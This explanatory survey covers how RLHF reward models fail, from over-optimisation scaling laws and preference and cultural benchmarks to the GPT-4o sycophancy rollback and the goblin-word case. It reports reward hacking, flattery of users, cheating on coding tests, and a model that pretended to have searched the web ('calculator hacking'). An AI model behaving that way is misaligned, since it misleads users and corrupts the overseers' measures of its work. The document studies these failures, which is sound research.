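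## How well reward models judge unfamiliar answers and preferences

The reward model in RLHF is accurate mainly on answers like those annotators compared. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that training itself moves the language model away from such answers.

The reward model's errors don't average out, because training favours any answer the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training reinforced this pattern until the training run collapsed. Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

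### How true reward rises and then falls

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

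They measured how far the language model had moved as d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured relative to the start:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the gain fades. Each method has its own values of a and b. The slope of the best-of-N curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

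If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the gain peaks at about 147 answers per prompt and falls back to zero at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, but it also needs more KL divergence for the same gain, so d doesn't measure optimisation equally well for both methods.

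Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Random error alone can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half of any gain in the proxy score, so it never falls. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become more unusual.

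### What newer experiments add

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold score. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization.

Optimising against an imperfect reward can make true reward rise and then fall, but other patterns are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward may also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

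Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

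where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million adds only about 38%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which fitted far better than M or √M, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they have not tested the formula on a model being trained with reinforcement learning.

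Developers can also collect new labels as the model changes. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each time labelling the current model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The best method kept all the earlier pairs and restarted the language model from its SFT version in every round. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. The language model had only 410 million parameters, and the labels again came from a larger reward model instead of people.

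The same pattern appears when an LLM judge scores answers against a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate medical test. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak.

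If the stronger judge were just stricter by a fixed amount, the two scores would move together. But its errors could still change as the answers change, and no person graded the answers. Yang and colleagues reduced the science loss to 16.4 points by ignoring a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. This slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it.

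### Judging which style a user wants

A reward model can also fail on ordinary answers if it misjudges what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four answers to one task, written by models from a pool of seven. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these has five levels, and the levels assigned to any two answers differ by at least eight in total across the five.

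A model then read all four answers and wrote a prompt to suit each one. In an item about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. With two paraphrases of each prompt, every item has 12 prompts.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best at picking the intended answer from four was Qwen3 235B, a general language model prompted to rank the answers. It was right 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters, did about as well, at 49.16%. It also had the best score on pairs of answers, 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing.

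The same Skywork model scores 78.4% on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which consists mainly of sets of one good answer and three bad ones. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a reward model can be good at rejecting bad answers but poor at matching a good answer to a particular user.

Rewording a prompt often changed how reward models ranked the answers. The Skywork model ranked all four answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3 235B did so only 16% of the time. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent but right only 25% of the time. Two models trained with DPO were about as consistent as Skywork, at 56% and 59%, but picked the intended answer only 30–31% of the time.

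Language models wrote all the answers and tailored prompts in RMGAP, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. Real users might sometimes prefer an answer other than the intended one. Zhou and Li also did not test whether a reward model's high score on RMGAP leads to a better chatbot.

Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling, but they were a poor guide to performance in reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained one language model with each of 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the language model or had learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. A developer who takes the top-ranked reward model could therefore do worse than one who trains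 a lower-ranked one on suitable data.

### Languages and cultures missing from the data

According to *Relic* (2025), nearly all open reward models were trained on preferences in languages with plenty of digital text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) tested reward models on 10 cultures, each in its own language. The best model picked the culturally appropriate answer from four options with an average accuracy of 76.5%. Scores were lower and more variable in languages with fewer resources, and questions about values were the hardest.

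The questions differed between languages, so a low score in one language could mean harder questions. But difficulty alone can't explain why a reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% in Vietnamese and 77.5% in English, because Qwen3 235B scored 78.4% and 71.5% on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit cultural label, than on the cultural content of an answer.

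*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer reward models beat earlier baselines on a general benchmark translated into 23 languages. But Zhang and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well reward models trained a chatbot for cultural tasks, while scores on their own test explained more than 60%. Translating a general test evidently misses much of what differs between cultures.

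### Which answers to compare

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that DPO cannot directly make a good answer more likely if that answer appears in no preference pair. The answer's probability can change only as a side effect of changes to other answers. In their experiments, raising the quality of the preferred answers consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

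This seems to conflict with Olmo 3, where adding weak models and rejecting the worst answer helped. But Pan and colleagues also note that a model learns nothing from DPO when the chosen and rejected answers are too similar, which is how the Olmo team explained its disappointing first dataset.

Developers can draw the answers from the current model or from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources, using the same automatic judge to label every pair of answers. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

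| Model | Before | Trained on its own answers | Trained on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 34.0 | 27.7 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 13.7 | 20.8 |
| Zephyr 7B after a round on other models' answers | 20.8 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what the labels reward, and then needs high-quality answers close to its own. The Zephyr results fit this well, because the better source of answers changed after one round. A weak model may produce few answers worth promoting. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use a model's own answers once it is good enough: with large enough batches, each update makes the next set of answers cover the target better.

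Many pipelines generate N answers, choose the best and reject a random one or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Let F be the share of the generating model's answers that are no better than a given answer. If each answer is individually rare and the rejected one is an independent random draw, the learned reward is approximately

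(N − 1) log F + a constant

An answer at the 90th percentile therefore scores 0.59 points above the median answer when N is 2 and 4.1 points above it when N is 8. A larger N makes the difference easier to learn but narrows the range of comparisons. The chosen answer is below the median only if all N answers are, which happens 25% of the time when N is 2 and 0.4% when N is 8. With N at 8, the reward model is therefore trained on almost no comparisons between two mediocre answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers uses most of the budget.

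### Written critiques

A label that records only the judge's choice, not the reason for it, is a weak training signal for reward models that write a critique before choosing. Suppose such a model judges half of its pairs soundly and guesses on the rest. It chooses correctly 75% of the time, and a third of its correct choices are lucky guesses. If its reward depended only on whether it chose correctly, training would also reinforce the critiques behind those guesses.

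*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading models gave flawed critiques for 20–30% of their correct choices. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers accurate. The human annotator had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. On mathematics problems, correct answers seldom came with invalid reasoning.

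One team rewarded models for choosing the better of two answers, and added a bonus if the choice was correct and the model's critique made the same main points as a human's. Two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, then chose more accurately on unseen pairs than when only the choice was rewarded. Because few datasets contain human critiques, the team also trained another model to predict the reward where critiques were missing.

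A critique can differ from the annotator's and still be sound, so the 20–30% may overstate the problem. Wang and colleagues checked their similarity measure on only 49 examples. It also rewards agreement with a particular annotator's reasons, which could pass on that person's bias in more detail than a simple choice would.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Verifiable rewards avoid annotators' preferences. A unit test gives the same result whether or not the code comes with a friendly explanation. But many useful tasks, such as giving medical advice or explaining a field of research, have no answer that a program can check. Developers use rubrics and reward models for these tasks, which brings back the risk of over-optimisation.

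An automatic check can also reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward combined accuracy with points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. The model learned to earn these extra points, and its reward stayed at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers on unseen questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

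Even an accurate check doesn't control behaviour it doesn't test. For example, OLMo 3 became more likely to agree with users' opinions during its final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards.

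## Records from deployed chatbots

Companies test their models before release, so a bias that appears in a retraining experiment might never reach the public. Evidence that some biases do reach users comes mainly from companies' own investigations. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases, one in which ChatGPT flattered its users and one in which it kept mentioning goblins.

### The GPT-4o rollback

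On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI first explained, in the post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

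OpenAI gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, and its developers often test many small changes separately, then combine them. The April update changed how memory, newer data and user feedback were used. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the shift. This fits the audit of Chatbot Arena, where users' votes also favoured the more agreeable answer.

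Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but separate tests can miss a combined effect. Suppose answers that correct the user start with a total reward 0.25 points higher than answers that agree with them, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. After any one change, the correcting answers still lead by 0.15, but after all three, the agreeing answers lead by 0.05. Strong optimisation can then turn this small lead into a large change in behaviour.

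User feedback is a plausible cause, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports retraining the model without the ratings reward to isolate its effect. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automatic behaviour tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like the update, but the A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well.

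Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, and later called that decision wrong. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

User approval remained hard to interpret. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users who had become attached to GPT-4o complained about the new model's manner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). People may value a chatbot's warmth without wanting flattery, but a thumbs-up doesn't show which one they liked.

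### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The second case is a harmless habit, but OpenAI traced it further into the training process. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted another investigation.

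This time, the staff found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. Part of this difference is due to the personality's system prompt, which called for playful language. The people who chose Nerdy may also have asked different questions.

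To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the rewards given during reinforcement learning to outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the words themselves. But training makes every part of a rewarded output more likely, as with the heading in the egg example.

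OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. If the rate tripled from 300 to 900 mentions per 100,000 responses with the prompt, for example, it might have risen from 4 to 12 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, and described a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
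2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the outputs it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as SFT data.
5. Training on them makes the model use the word even more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search supports the fourth step of the loop but doesn't show how much the reused outputs added to the habit. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them. Controlled studies of repeated training on model-written text have shown that such a loop can amplify a bias.

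### Repairs and the case of GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4's responses fell after the withdrawal, but two-thirds of all mentions had come from Nerdy responses, so a large fall was likely even if the model had not changed.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit no longer depended on that prompt. As a temporary measure, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

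*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models, which were fine-tuned on answers that always mentioned goblins. After training with a persona prompt, such as the first line of the Nerdy prompt, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. If the model had first been trained on goblin answers without a system prompt, the rates after persona training were 72.8% with the persona prompt and 68.0% with other prompts.

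The rate with other prompts was already 46.4% after the first stage alone, so the persona training added about 22 points. This suggests that reused outputs may matter partly because rewarding a habit in one personality can strengthen it everywhere once it is part of a model's ordinary behaviour. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which may spread habits differently. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model under a programmer prompt, and it learned to cheat on coding tests. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to.

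They also tested a fix, a KL penalty that keeps a model's answers without a system prompt close to those it gave before training. In the coding experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less with all four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Unlike a filter for creature words, it doesn't require developers to know in advance which habit will spread.

### Why chatbots overuse certain words

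The goblin case had a recognisable source, but the origin of more common habits, such as overusing "delve" and "intricate", is less clear. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could explain them. They had the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and Meta's fine-tuned Instruct version each continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020.

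The Instruct model used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. The rate for "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, though 0.6 represents only one or two uses. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the real abstracts did. This links the overuse to fine-tuning but not to a specific step, because the Instruct model had gone through SFT, safety training and DPO. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because no one had shown that the other steps contribute.

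They then tested whether people prefer text with these words. The Instruct model wrote many versions of 50 abstracts, and the researchers selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of the overused words. They left out "delve" and other words already well known as signs of AI writing. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators there. They excluded nearly half, mainly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

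Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. A simple test found this significantly different from 50%, but it treated ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and pairs, but compared the preference rate with zero rather than 50%. Its published estimates put 52.4% about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so the apparent preference could easily be due to chance.

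If the preference is real, it could be a cause despite its small size. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as typical weights for the KL penalty. In theory, training to the optimum with those weights would multiply the odds of the preferred version by between 2.6 and about 15,000. It is harder to explain why participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Participants may have recognised the word as typical of AI, but Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data.

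### Competing explanations for overused words

Confirming that annotators prefer certain words would not explain why. Their dialects might favour those words, or younger annotators might prefer words that were already becoming more common. People who skim unfamiliar text may also treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. A study by Juzek, summarised in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. A dialect of English can't directly explain overuse in other languages, but the model may be applying patterns it learned from English.

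Preference training may change a model's wording even without human annotators. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of answers labelled by an LLM judge. On three tests, the trained model used "seem to be" and its variants 4.1 times as often as before, and "appear to be" 2.1 times as often. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preferences, but they compared the model only before and after training, so the candidate answers could also have contributed.

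Fine-tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the fine-tuned version used none, while GPT-4.1 used 10.62. The paper attributes the differences between companies' models to RLHF, but the companies also use different pretraining and SFT data. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on word overuse and concludes that the mechanism is unsettled.

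### How far outsiders can check

Companies decide which incidents to explain and how much to reveal. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o "relatively thin" but welcomed the second as similar to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The goblin account gives percentages but omits the number of datasets audited and the size of the reward difference. Users or staff had noticed both habits before OpenAI explained them, so these cases can't show how often less noticeable biases reach users.

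Outsiders can measure a chatbot's behaviour, but the model may change without notice. Wu and colleagues describe how Xiaomi replaced a model in September 2026 to reduce repeated tool calls, without changing the name developers use for it. They also found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models, and point out that users' complaints aren't enough to identify a cause in training.

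Replaying real conversations is a more systematic method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an existing OpenAI model, had a new model write the next answer and looked for misbehaviour. They found that this would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. OpenAI explains, in a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

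The method can still badly underestimate a known problem. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues also tried public chat logs, which gave weaker but useful predictions, so independent researchers could use such logs to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but not to identify the reward or dataset responsible.

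To investigate causes, outsiders need models with public training data and saved versions from each training stage. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) used OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 to study why models recommend particular brands. The preference for certain brands grew during DPO in all three training pipelines tested. DPO did not reliably move the OLMo models toward the brands that Qwen3 32B recommended, even though Qwen3 32B wrote many of OLMo 3's chosen answers.
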